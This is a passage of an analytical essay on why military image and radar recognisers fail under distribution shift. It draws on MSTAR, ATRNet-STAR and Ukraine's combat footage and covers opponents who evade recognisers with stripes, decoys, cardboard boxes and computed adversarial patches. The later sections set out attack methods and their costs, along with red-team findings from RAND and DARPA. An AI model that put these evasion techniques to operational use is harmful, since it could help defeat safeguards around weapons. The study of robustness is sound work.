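The argument from scale gets mixed support here. Larger models generally beat smaller ones, as it predicts, but the gains were modest: the bigger RT-DETR scored about two points more than the middle-sized one across the whole set. RT-DETR and YOLO-World, which had learned from more data than the others, came out on top. However, D-FINE had learned from COCO alone and came close to them, so their lead may owe as much to design as to data. The YOLO results are harder to square with a steady transfer of progress. YOLOv5 dates from 2020, and the versions after it brought changes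 meant to improve accuracy. Yet as released it scored 15.4% from the air, while the best entries of versions 8 to 11 scored between 13.3 and 13.6%. Since the aerial part consists of only 654 frames from 13 videos, a gap of two points could be chance, but there is no sign that the later versions do better. (YOLOv5 is also the version that Russia's V2U drone reportedly carries. Whoever built the V2U presumably trained it on other images, so the score doesn't transfer.)

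Fine-tuning on VisDrone, which contains drone images of streets without tanks, raised all the detectors' scores on the military set's aerial images by about 3 to 10 points. It also lowered all their scores on the ground-level images, by 6 to 16 points. An army that fine-tunes a recogniser for its latest front could lose performance elsewhere in the same way, and would notice only if it kept testing under the old conditions.

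Some of the low scores overstate the practical problem. The detectors occasionally drew a box around a tank's hull and left out the gun barrel, which reduces the overlap with the annotator's box but would hardly matter to an operator. The researchers acknowledge that a looser standard might have given higher and more relevant scores. The effects of location, viewpoint and snow also cannot be separated in this set, because all the aerial footage comes from France and all the ground footage from Norway, where part of the recording took place in snow.

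Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The low scores make that plausible, but the researchers trained no detector on military images, so the study doesn't measure how much such training would help. Maven's recovery in Ukraine suggests that the gain can be large. The researchers plan to include military training data in their next experiments but warn that such datasets are still scarce.

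## Gaps in the training data

An army can photograph its own tanks from every side, but not the enemy's. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) say it is impossible to collect enough labelled radar images in a defence setting, because developers may not have access to the vehicles or to the radar that will later be used to find them. Developers have to rely on captured vehicles, parade footage and whatever drones and satellites record.

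Other scenes are scarce in the training data because they seldom happen. Surrendering soldiers, wounded men and ambulances take up very little of any war's footage, yet the laws of war protect all three. Ordinary training gives such scenes almost no weight. If one scene in 10,000 shows a surrender, a network that gets every surrender wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Developers can show the network the rare pictures more often, but then it mainly fits those few examples more closely.

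Recognisers are also hard to test on rare scenes. If developers hold back 20 independent clips of surrender for testing, a recogniser that misses 14% of surrenders, or about one in seven, would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. A perfect score therefore can't rule out an error rate that high.

Images need correct labels even when they are plentiful, and in combat nobody may know for certain what a blurred vehicle was. If annotators regularly mistake one type of howitzer for another, a network that repeats their mistake will score higher on a test set they labelled than one that tells the howitzers apart. Secrecy causes a different shortage, in which images exist but other developers can't use them, as with the European test footage described above. Allied firms can train on Ukraine's footage but can't take it back to their own countries.

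Images also go out of date. In RAND's cybersecurity datasets, which held no battlefield images, Steier and colleagues found that recency matters as well as quality. They recommend testing a system on separate segments of its data to estimate a decay rate, and from that a shelf life, the time until somebody has to retrain the system completely. If accuracy starts at 90%, falls by two points a month and must stay above 80%, the shelf life is five months. They also recommend standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes one measured quantity, for instance the brightness of an image, and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the old and the new data:

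$$D = \sup_x \big|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\big| .$$

A large $D$ reveals a shift before anyone has labelled a new image. The test would miss concept shift, such as when delivery vans start to carry soldiers. RAND's work gives no decay rate for pictures of tanks, but researchers could run the same kind of test on any archive of dated drone footage.

### Radar images of ten vehicles

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images from the 1990s released by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. An aircraft using a single radar band collected its 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 armoured carrier and a bulldozer. Most of the public images were taken at one grassy site, with the radar pointed 15° or 17° below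 the horizontal. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

In the standard test, a network learns from 3,671 images at 17° and then classifies 3,203 images at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% right. Camus and colleagues point out that the conditions are very favourable because both sets show the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, in the same places.

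Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a network's recognition accuracy depends on the vehicles themselves. Each image was 128 by 128 pixels, with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya set the central 96-by-96 square to zero in both training and testing, which left a border of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

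Radar specialists had warned about this effect by 2005. Shaya lists several earlier experiments. One team trained a network on the ground alone and got over 40% accuracy. Another trained a network on complete images and removed the ground only at test time. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached when the team covered the vehicles instead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace the problem partly to the data, because the texture of the ground and its contrast with the vehicle are much the same in the training and test images.

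### Shortcuts, and a story about tanks

The ground in MSTAR images is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting link to the object. A network learns shortcuts because the training loss doesn't penalise it for using the grass instead of the vehicle to predict the label.

Suppose a network must tell tanks from trucks using two clues. The vehicle's shape points to the right answer 90% of the time, and the ground does so 95% of the time, independently of the shape. If the classes are equally common, the shape multiplies the odds of the answer it points to by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and the ground multiplies them by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The ground outweighs the shape whenever they conflict, so the most accurate possible network always gives the answer the ground suggests and scores 95%. In a new place, where the ground is unrelated to the vehicle, it scores 50%,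 although the shape alone would still give 90%. When both clues point to the same wrong answer, the network gives that answer a probability above 99%. A test set from the original field would not reveal the drop in accuracy or the overconfidence.

People often explain shortcuts with a story about the US Army training a network to find tanks among trees. In the usual version, the network classifies every test photograph correctly but fails in the field. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks. The story circulates in many variants, without a dataset or report that would let anyone check it, so it is not evidence that this happened.

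MSTAR is better evidence than the anecdote because it is public and anyone can repeat the experiment, but the result is less clear-cut. The network in the story had learned nothing about tanks, whereas Shaya's network scored 98.5% when given only the vehicles. The vehicles contained enough information for nearly the whole score, but training on complete images did not require a network to rely on them alone.

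### New scenes and new angles

A team at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR as a harder successor to MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a wood and two kinds of open ground, at four depression angles. Eight people collected the data over six months, and then 14 annotators and two inspectors spent about four months on the labels. They could check each label against ordinary photographs and records of where every vehicle stood. Nobody has such photographs and records for an enemy column. The dataset is usually said to contain 194,324 images, but that counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct.

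Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the dataset, each time changing one condition between training and testing. The table gives the highest accuracy any network reached and the results for ConvNeXt, the family of networks that Shaya also used.

| Training images | Test images | Best network (%) | ConvNeXt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| random 70% | other 30% | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| one radar band | another band | 89.2 | 88.4 |
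| one polarisation | other polarisations | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| depression angle 15° | 30° | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| depression angle 15° | 60° | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| open ground | city, factory, wood | 33.6 | 16.5 |
| vehicle seen from 0–60° | seen from 60–360° | 29.0 | 21.1 |

The networks performed fairly well when the radar signal changed, such as in its polarisation (the orientation of its waves), but much worse when the vehicle was rotated relative to the radar. Among the unfamiliar directions, they did best between 300° and 360°, where the top score was 46.7%, possibly because those directions mirror the ones in the training set and most vehicles look similar from the left and the right.

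Moving the vehicle away from the centre of the image matters less if the training images also show off-centre vehicles. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are all randomly offset, and the best network still reached 96.4% on the random split. That figure is probably too high, because a random split puts nearly identical views of the same parked vehicle in both the training and test sets.

*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) reports a direct test of shifting and rotating, with 93% accuracy on MSTAR and 41% on ATRNet-STAR. These numbers are not reliable, because the second table lists T-72s and other military vehicles, which ATRNet-STAR doesn't contain, and the paper credits the dataset to an American report of 2020. The text also describes a single trained network, but the second table includes four classes missing from the first.

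A shortcut learned in one scene can mislead the network in another. Shaya trained the network on the two kinds of open ground and tested it in the city, the factory and the wood. Accuracy on complete images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. When the network saw only the ground, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, close to guessing. This suggests the network had been using the ground itself, because if the vehicle's outline or shadow had leaked past the blanked square, some of that accuracy should have survived the move. With the ground blanked out instead, accuracy in the new scenes was 30.8%, higher than the 22.8% for complete images, so the ground was misleading the network there.

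The shortcut explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy. The accuracy of a network given images without the ground still dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%. The vehicles' own radar images had changed, because buildings and trees blocked some echoes and added others. Differences in viewing direction may also have contributed, as the team collected the city images every 5° around the vehicle and the open-ground images only every 30°. But the team also collected the factory images every 30°, and accuracy on those was hardly better.

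Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt, so it relied more on the ground. In new scenes, it scored 16.8%. This is some evidence that pre-training on more radar images does not by itself reduce a network's reliance on the ground, although 180,000 images is far fewer than the 400 million used to train CLIP, and Shaya tried only one way of fine-tuning.

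Missing viewpoints also reduce accuracy. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type, taken at one, two or three of the four depression angles, and tested them at the angles left out. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the 230 images over more angles didn't help, since each angle then had fewer images. More angles might help if the number of images also grew, but Shaya did not test that.

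Real image libraries are more uneven, covering most vehicles from most angles but with a few gaps. To imitate this, Shaya trained a network on all 40 types at 15° and on 30 of them also at 60°, then tested it on the remaining ten at 60°. It identified 9.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without any images from 60°. About 98% of the wrong answers were types it had trained on at 60°. It had apparently learned that an image from that angle must show one of those 30.

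If an army's image library shows its own vehicles from every angle but a new enemy vehicle from only one, the system could label the enemy vehicle as the army's own. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes using the radar's angle, which operators know, to send an image to an analyst whenever the library has no image of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle.

### Simulated, altered and borrowed images

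A radar simulator can generate training images of an enemy tank that nobody can photograph. It needs a 3D model of the vehicle, a description of its materials and the settings of the radar, and it labels every image automatically. One team trained networks only on simulated images, and the networks classified 91% of real images correctly. But Camus and colleagues later explained that the simulated images in the dataset it used, SAMPLE, came from 3D models of the same individual vehicles that appear in the real images. SAMPLE's developers had also shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones, which requires knowing in advance which vehicle each image shows.

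Camus and colleagues tried the same methods under more realistic conditions. They simulated the radar precisely, took vehicle models from the internet and made no attempt to copy the surroundings. The vehicle models had ordinary errors, such as a raised bulldozer blade that should have been on the ground and a truck that was 40 cm too long. When trained on these images, the method that had scored 91% correctly classified only 20% of the real MSTAR test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks converged normally during training, so the developers had no sign of the problem.

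The best remedy in the study combined domain randomisation with adversarial training. Domain randomisation varies the simulated images so widely that a real image may look like one more variation. Adversarial training changes the pixels of each training image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the result. Together they brought accuracy to 75%. Networks trained on real MSTAR images reach about 99%, so a gap of about 24 points remained. Part of this gap arises because MSTAR's real training images show the same individual vehicles as its test images, which makes the test easier.

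Developers can also use a generative network to retouch simulated images until they resemble measured ones. Two teams reached almost 95% accuracy this way, but they needed real measurements to train the network, and it couldn't retouch vehicle types missing from those measurements. The method therefore can't be used for a new enemy vehicle, where simulation would be most useful.

A cheaper way to fill these gaps is augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images to the training set. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists several methods, including shifting, rotating, flipping, adding noise and covering parts of the image. Augmentation works when developers know what will vary. When Camus and colleagues shifted their simulated images at random by up to five pixels, the accuracy of plain adversarial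 training doubled from 27% to 54%. Adding noise while randomly switching off parts of the network was less dependable. It raised accuracy from 64% to 88% on the favourable SAMPLE data, but lowered it from 43% to 30% on the realistic images with the random shifts.

Altering an image can't add the far side of a vehicle that the radar imaged only from the front. Rotating a radar image doesn't help much either, because the shadow rotates with it and ends up where no real shadow would fall. Li and colleagues' network, HDANet, combines augmentation with a mask that separates the vehicle from the ground. In the later tests on ATRNet-STAR, it correctly labelled 33.6% of vehicles in new scenes, as shown in the table, twice the result for ConvNeXt.

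Few-shot learning adapts a network already trained on many images of other things, using a handful of examples of each new class. Liu and colleagues trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, then gave them five labelled images per class from other radar datasets. The earlier training helped a lot with vehicles and aircraft but not noticeably with ships. Five images may be all that an army has of a new weapon, but they can cover only a few angles and backgrounds, and they leave none for testing.

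### Ukraine's archives

Ukraine has tackled the shortage of training data by collecting drone footage on a large scale. Its OCHI system has stored well over two million hours of video since 2022, according to CNA's *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026). DW reports that more than five terabytes arrive every day.

The part that developers can train on is much smaller. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays an account by The New York Times, reports that the defence ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, holds more than five million frames (called "videos" in the headline). At thirty frames per second, that would make about 46 hours of video. The frames presumably come from far more than 46 hours of fighting, as annotators seldom need every frame. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*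 reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, spoke in March 2026 of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The number of flights is the better measure of variety, because frames from one flight usually share the same place, light and weather.

About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), and up to 12 British firms may now train models there. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that the data must stay inside Ukraine's protected system. Firms pay nothing but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. DW's description of the arrangement as "direct access" to the two million hours doesn't fit these accounts.

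The closed system protects military secrets, but it makes some mistakes harder to find. According to Fakti.bg, firms have no direct access to the entire archive. A developer who can't browse all of it may not notice that most pictures of a certain launcher come from one winter or one village, and that kind of skew can lead a model to learn a shortcut.

Secrecy hasn't kept Ukrainian combat videos from Russia. CNA describes a report by the AI company Anthropic about a small, probably freelance Russian team that scraped such videos, sorted them into "enemy" and "friendly", and trained drone targeting software on them.

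The original Avengers annotators followed written rules, but the public accounts of the newer platform don't explain who checks the labels or how often annotators disagree. According to those accounts, the labels cover tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, by day and by night. Neither Antoniuk nor Fakti.bg mentions labels for surrendering soldiers, wounded people or medical vehicles.

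How the footage is recorded may make that gap worse. United24 Media describes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including a soldier jumping aside and a driver swerving to escape a drone. If most clips come from attacks, they will rarely show people whom a pilot saw and spared, and a network will have few examples of when not to strike.

Few results from the platform have been published. According to Fakti.bg, the head of one company said that false signals stayed below 5% during training, but the account doesn't define a false signal or describe a test in combat.

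### From one front to another war

Britain also wants the data for its own forces. The uses under consideration include decision support and target identification, according to a defence source in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). None of the accounts of Avengers Labs mentions a trial, in another theatre, of a recogniser trained on Ukrainian data.

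The closest measurements come from other data and are discouraging. The success rate of Maven's models fell by more than half from Afghanistan to the Philippines. In ATRNet-STAR, the best network was right only a third of the time after a move from open ground to cluttered scenes, even though the radar and the vehicle types stayed the same.

How much of the training data carries over to another war will depend on who fights and where. A war between Russia and a NATO member on the Baltic would involve many of the same vehicles, in similar forests and snow. But one over Taiwan would involve Chinese ships, and the published lists of labelled objects contain no ships. The few-shot results suggest that training on land vehicles is unlikely to make up for that gap.

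Ukraine could use its own archive to partly test whether its models would work abroad. It could train a recogniser on footage from every sector of the front except one, test it on the omitted sector, and repeat this for each of the others. A steep fall in accuracy between neighbouring sectors would be a strong warning against using the models abroad. A good result would be weaker evidence that they would work there, since all the sectors are in one country and involve the same two armies.

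## An opponent who changes what the system sees

The weather on a battlefield does not depend on whether a recogniser is in use. If a truck's appearance varies more or less at random with the weather, a recogniser that fails on 2% of possible appearances will miss about 2% of trucks. An opponent who discovers which appearances it misses can make all their trucks look that way. The recogniser may then miss nearly every one, even though its weights and test score have not changed.

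An opponent also reacts to the recogniser's success. Opponents have little reason to repaint trucks until the system starts finding them, so disguises tend to appear once it has begun to do damage. In Ben-David's bound the target domain $T$ was fixed, but here $T$ depends on the rule $h$ that the army deploys, so developers can't collect images from $T$ until the rule is in use.

### What it costs to hide

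Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his input from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$ before Jury classifies it. He receives $+1$ if the classifier accepts him and $-1$ if it rejects him, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and makes the change only if it costs less than that. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) states the same condition for any gain $u$ and assumes that the change leaves the true label alone,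 just as a military truck is still a military truck after it is repainted.

On a supply road, "acceptance" means passing as something not worth attacking. Take a truck worth $100,000 and a recogniser that relies on one cue, its paint. If recognition raises the chance of losing the truck on a trip by five percentage points, removing the cue is worth $g = \$5{,}000$ per trip to the opponent. He will do it if the cost per trip, $c$, is lower. The recogniser therefore costs him

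$$\min(c,\, g)$$

per trip, because he either pays for the disguise or accepts the risk, whichever is cheaper.

A $500 paint job that lasts 20 trips costs the opponent $25 a trip, so if the opponent's losses count as the army's gains, the recogniser is worth $25 a trip instead of $5,000. If the opponent could remove the cue only by taking long detours, at $3,000 a trip in fuel and delay, the recogniser would be worth $3,000 a trip even though it found no trucks. The original model would count this as a failure, because its Jury cares only about accuracy. If hiding costs more than $5,000 a trip, nobody hides and the recogniser keeps its full value, but its score on last month's pictures is the same in all three cases.

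A developer can respond by choosing cues that an opponent would find hard to give up. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to his malware defeats its purpose. Their algorithm uses a cost function, an estimate of how hard each change is for the spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when that estimate was wrong and only a little gaming took place, although they modelled the gaming instead of observing it. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable for some cost functions.

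A crew can easily repaint a tank, but removing its gun or tracks would leave it unable to fire or move. Ordinary training does not make a network favor the features that are harder to change. The networks trained on MSTAR relied partly on the ground around the vehicle, which a driver can change by parking somewhere else.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) explains that the standard model assumes an opponent who knows the classifier perfectly and always makes the best possible change, whereas real people sometimes spend effort on changes that don't help them. Hardt and colleagues doubt that a classifier can be kept secret, since information leaks and outsiders can learn from its decisions. An army that hid its recogniser to exploit the opponent's imperfect knowledge would face the same problem, because he can see which of his trucks are destroyed. Secrecy can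 also backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers a developer who hides the classifier but prepares for an opponent who knows it. Small differences between the real classifier and the opponent's guess can make that preparation fail completely.

### The striped trucks

At the end of May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white stripes, similar to the "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the stripes appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. This timing fits the theory, since the disguise came after the recogniser had apparently succeeded.

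Nobody appears to have published measurements of how the stripes affect recognition. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training images "would certainly have an effect". Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes trucks outside the training distribution and may work better than many people realise. Both were reasoning from how recognisers learn, and neither reported testing one on a striped truck. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a July note from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, repeats the argument without adding data. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) concludes that the paint "may or may not work".

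Russian units' continued painting of trucks is weak evidence too. In the example above, paint at $25 a trip pays for itself if it defeats only one recognition in 200. But the stripes also make a truck easier for people to notice. If they raised the chance of losing the truck to a human pilot by one percentage point, that would add $1,000 to the expected cost of each trip, and the paint would have to defeat about 20% of recognitions to be worthwhile. The Macedonian newspaper Nezavisen Vesnik says such paint makes sense only deep behind the front, where fewer scouts and drone pilots are watching.

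Paint may have little effect on heat-sensing cameras, according to analysts cited in Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*, but this helps only drones that carry such cameras.

The stripes' effect also depends on who picks the target. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, which conflicts with expert claims that Ukraine's Hornet drones find targets by themselves. If he is right, the stripes might stop the software from flagging a truck, but an operator who sees it on the screen can still choose it. After that, the drone only has to track the truck, and the stripes' strong contrast may even make tracking easier.

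Measuring such an effect would be hard even with good records. British Admiralty figures from 1918, reported by Fast Company, show that submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12%. Of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones. The painted ships may have sailed on more dangerous routes, or the paint may have attracted attackers and then spoiled their aim. Striped trucks would be equally hard to assess if Russian units painted mainly those that drive the most dangerous roads.

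In 2023, images showed valuable Russian aircraft with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She did not name any models or give an error rate.

### Marines under a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the best-known evasion of a military recogniser in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads understand their surroundings, had built a system to detect people. Business Insider reports that its engineers spent six days improving it with a team of Marines. Eight Marines then tried to touch the system's robot, which stood in the middle of a traffic circle, without being detected, and the system detected none of them. According to Inquirer Technology's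 *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they approached, and one dressed as a tree.

All the news reports retell Scharre's account, so they count as one source. The trial was also small. If a detector caught each disguised person 31% of the time, independently, all eight would get past it about one time in twenty. Marines who shared a box were not independent cases, so the result is even less precise. The detector had trained for days on Marines who mostly walked normally, and a modern one might do better.

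The story does show that an opponent can defeat a network without knowing its weights. The Marines had spent a week around the machine and guessed that it detected walking human shapes. Their disguises cost almost nothing and would not have fooled a human sentry.

In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra ran a similar experiment for the US Army's engineering research centre, using 1/35 scale plastic models of a Bradley fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier. They changed the models' appearance, photographed them with a smartphone and found that a convolutional network performed worse. The experiment was far from battlefield conditions, but it at least used visible physical changes instead of edited pixels.

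### Decoys

A decoy is built or painted to look like a real target, so it causes false detections, whereas disguise causes missed ones. RFE/RL reports that Russia painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its own bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

Decoys are attractive because they make an enemy waste weapons on false targets. Suppose an army has 20 rocket launchers and sets out 80 decoys, and the enemy's recogniser flags 90% of each. The recogniser finds real launchers as reliably as it did before, but only 18 of its 90 flags, or one in five, are correct. An enemy who sends a drone at every flag uses five drones for each launcher struck. At $6,000 a drone, the Hornet's reported price, that costs $30,000 instead of $6,000. Each decoy absorbs $5,400 worth of drones on average, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that, even before counting the launchers it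 saves.

In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe how false detections can take up so much of the checkers' time that their army has to ignore the recogniser. The team did not test decoys, partly for lack of time and money. They note that decoys have a drawback for the side that uses them, because each exposed decoy gives the enemy another training example. But the enemy first has to discover that the target was a decoy, which may not be obvious after an air strike.

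### Computed attacks are harder to use in the field

People choose crude disguises such as stripes, boxes and tyres by guessing which features a recogniser uses. An attacker can instead compute a disguise, called an adversarial example, using a copy of the network or a substitute. Thousands of papers study such attacks, and the results in digital tests are alarming.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker needs to know. Their small network correctly classified 73% of unaltered pictures from a standard set of everyday objects. An attacker with a perfect copy of the network cut this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to build a substitute from other pictures, still cut it to 18%, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. But the attacker could change every pixel in the picture, which in war would mean breaking into the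 opponent's computers.

The team computed coloured patches to fool three vehicle detectors, with full knowledge of how each one worked. Detection fell to nearly zero when the researchers inserted the patches into images digitally. For a physical test, they drove a Jeep through brush and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 ft (about 120 m). Printed patches sometimes led a detector to split the Jeep into two objects, but above about 100 ft the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. RAND estimates that a patch meant for surveillance aircraft at realistic distances would have to be at least as large as a football field.

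The report concludes that computed attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper, cruder methods often work better. The Jeep test supports this well for distant surveillance, but less well for small attack drones, which come much closer, although a drone has usually locked on by the last 100 ft. A sharper camera would also resolve a patch from farther away. The team describes the field results without giving detection rates, so readers cannot tell how often the patches worked at low altitude.

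A patch that fools a detector in 99% of frames could hide a vehicle for much longer than RAND calculates, because errors in successive frames are not independent. RAND argues that video at thirty frames per second would still yield a correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough for a tracker.

RAND also found that crude methods reduced accuracy more than computed ones with audio. A program that recognised Chinese speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after a computed attack, but only 56% with added static and 32% at a lower sampling rate. The comparison somewhat favours the crude methods, because the computed attack was designed for a different task, transcribing speech.

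These are laboratory results and small field trials. DARPA says nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems are "largely unknown". Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to fill this gap with a permanent red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team is to test autonomous ground and aerial systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to the official notice of March 2025, reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that the least explored question is how an opponent could combine several kinds of attack to cause real harm. No test results from SABER appear to be public.

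### More sensors, and their limits

Fooling a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at once is harder for an opponent than fooling a camera alone. If a disguise defeats each of three sensors 20% of the time, independently, it defeats a majority vote among them about 10% of the time and all three together less than 1% of the time. Hiding also takes more effort, because paint, for example, does not mask engine heat.

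Even without an opponent, sensors don't always fail independently. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with laser, radar and camera sensors killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues explain that in the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. By their count, two of the three sensors failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They propose that the software keep following an object even while its label changes. A weapon could do the same, but this would preserve the track without establishing which label is right. Extra sensors also add cost and weight, which matter on a cheap drone.

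### Retraining and the next disguise

Retraining can restore almost all the performance a detector loses to a disguise. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles placed in larger radar scenes, where it scored 57% on a measure of how well it found and identified vehicles. A simulated metal reflector on each vehicle lowered the score to 32%. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. But the reflectors in the new test looked like those in the new training images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would perform if an opponent switched to a different disguise.

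Before a recogniser can be retrained during a war, somebody has to notice that it is failing. A missed truck leaves no entry in its log, and RAND says that how long the failure goes unnoticed can depend on luck. Striped trucks are easy to notice, but a less conspicuous disguise might work for much longer. Humphreys told RFE/RL that a recogniser would need thousands of pictures of the new paint, after which the Russians could change the pattern. They may already have started, since later photographs show swirls instead of stripes. Old patterns can also harm their users, because a retrained recogniser could, as Nezavisen Vesnik points out, treat the stripes as a reliable sign of an enemy truck.

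No one has published how long this cycle takes at the front. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine is "continuously adapting" to new camouflage but declined to give details. RAND gives illustrative figures of hours for a software update, days to weeks to develop a fix and weeks to train personnel, but these don't come from Ukraine. The closest real cases are Maven's overnight retraining in 2022 and the week that Zvook needs to collect recordings of a new drone, but neither involved a disguise.

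The length matters because it determines how much of the time the recogniser is out of date. Let accuracy be $a$ when the recogniser knows the current disguise and $b$ when it doesn't. If the opponent changes the disguise every $T$ days and retraining takes $R$ days, with $R \le T$, the average accuracy is

$$a - (a-b)\,\frac{R}{T}.$$

If a recogniser is 80% accurate after retraining on a new disguise and 40% accurate before, and the opponent changes disguise every 30 days, a ten-day retraining cycle gives an average accuracy of 67% and a three-day cycle gives 76%. If retraining takes longer than the disguise lasts, the recogniser never catches up unless old patterns return. The retraining side has the advantage that it can send the same update to thousands of drones, while the opponent has to repaint every truck by hand.

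Whether the contest ever settles down is a question in performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results when somebody deploys a model with weights $\theta$. Each round of retraining fits the model to the data that the previous model produced:

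$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb E_{Z\sim \mathcal D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

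In a toy model of this, let $w$, between 0 and 1, be how heavily the recogniser relies on paint. The opponent repaints a share $kw$ of his trucks, and retraining then sets the new reliance to $1-kw$. If $k = 0.5$, because many units find repainting too much trouble, the reliance goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 and settles at two-thirds. If $k = 1$, it alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely, because the army drops paint as a cue, the opponent stops repainting, and paint becomes a good cue again.

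A stable model can still be inaccurate. It is the best model for the data its use produces, but those data may be very hard to classify if hiding is easy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that until the model becomes stable, its owner is using a model that doesn't fit the current data.

The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same data, regardless of when it is deployed. An army that has learned from one summer of drone attacks will respond differently the next time it faces the same recogniser. It may have bought heat-shielding covers in the meantime, or run out of camouflage paint.

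## Ergodicity: what it means and what learning needs

Combat violates the i.i.d. assumption that scenes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a test score can sometimes still predict later performance. Mathematicians have studied several weaker assumptions about how scenes follow one another. The best known is ergodicity, and critics of military AI sometimes argue that war is not ergodic.

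### Stationary and ergodic processes

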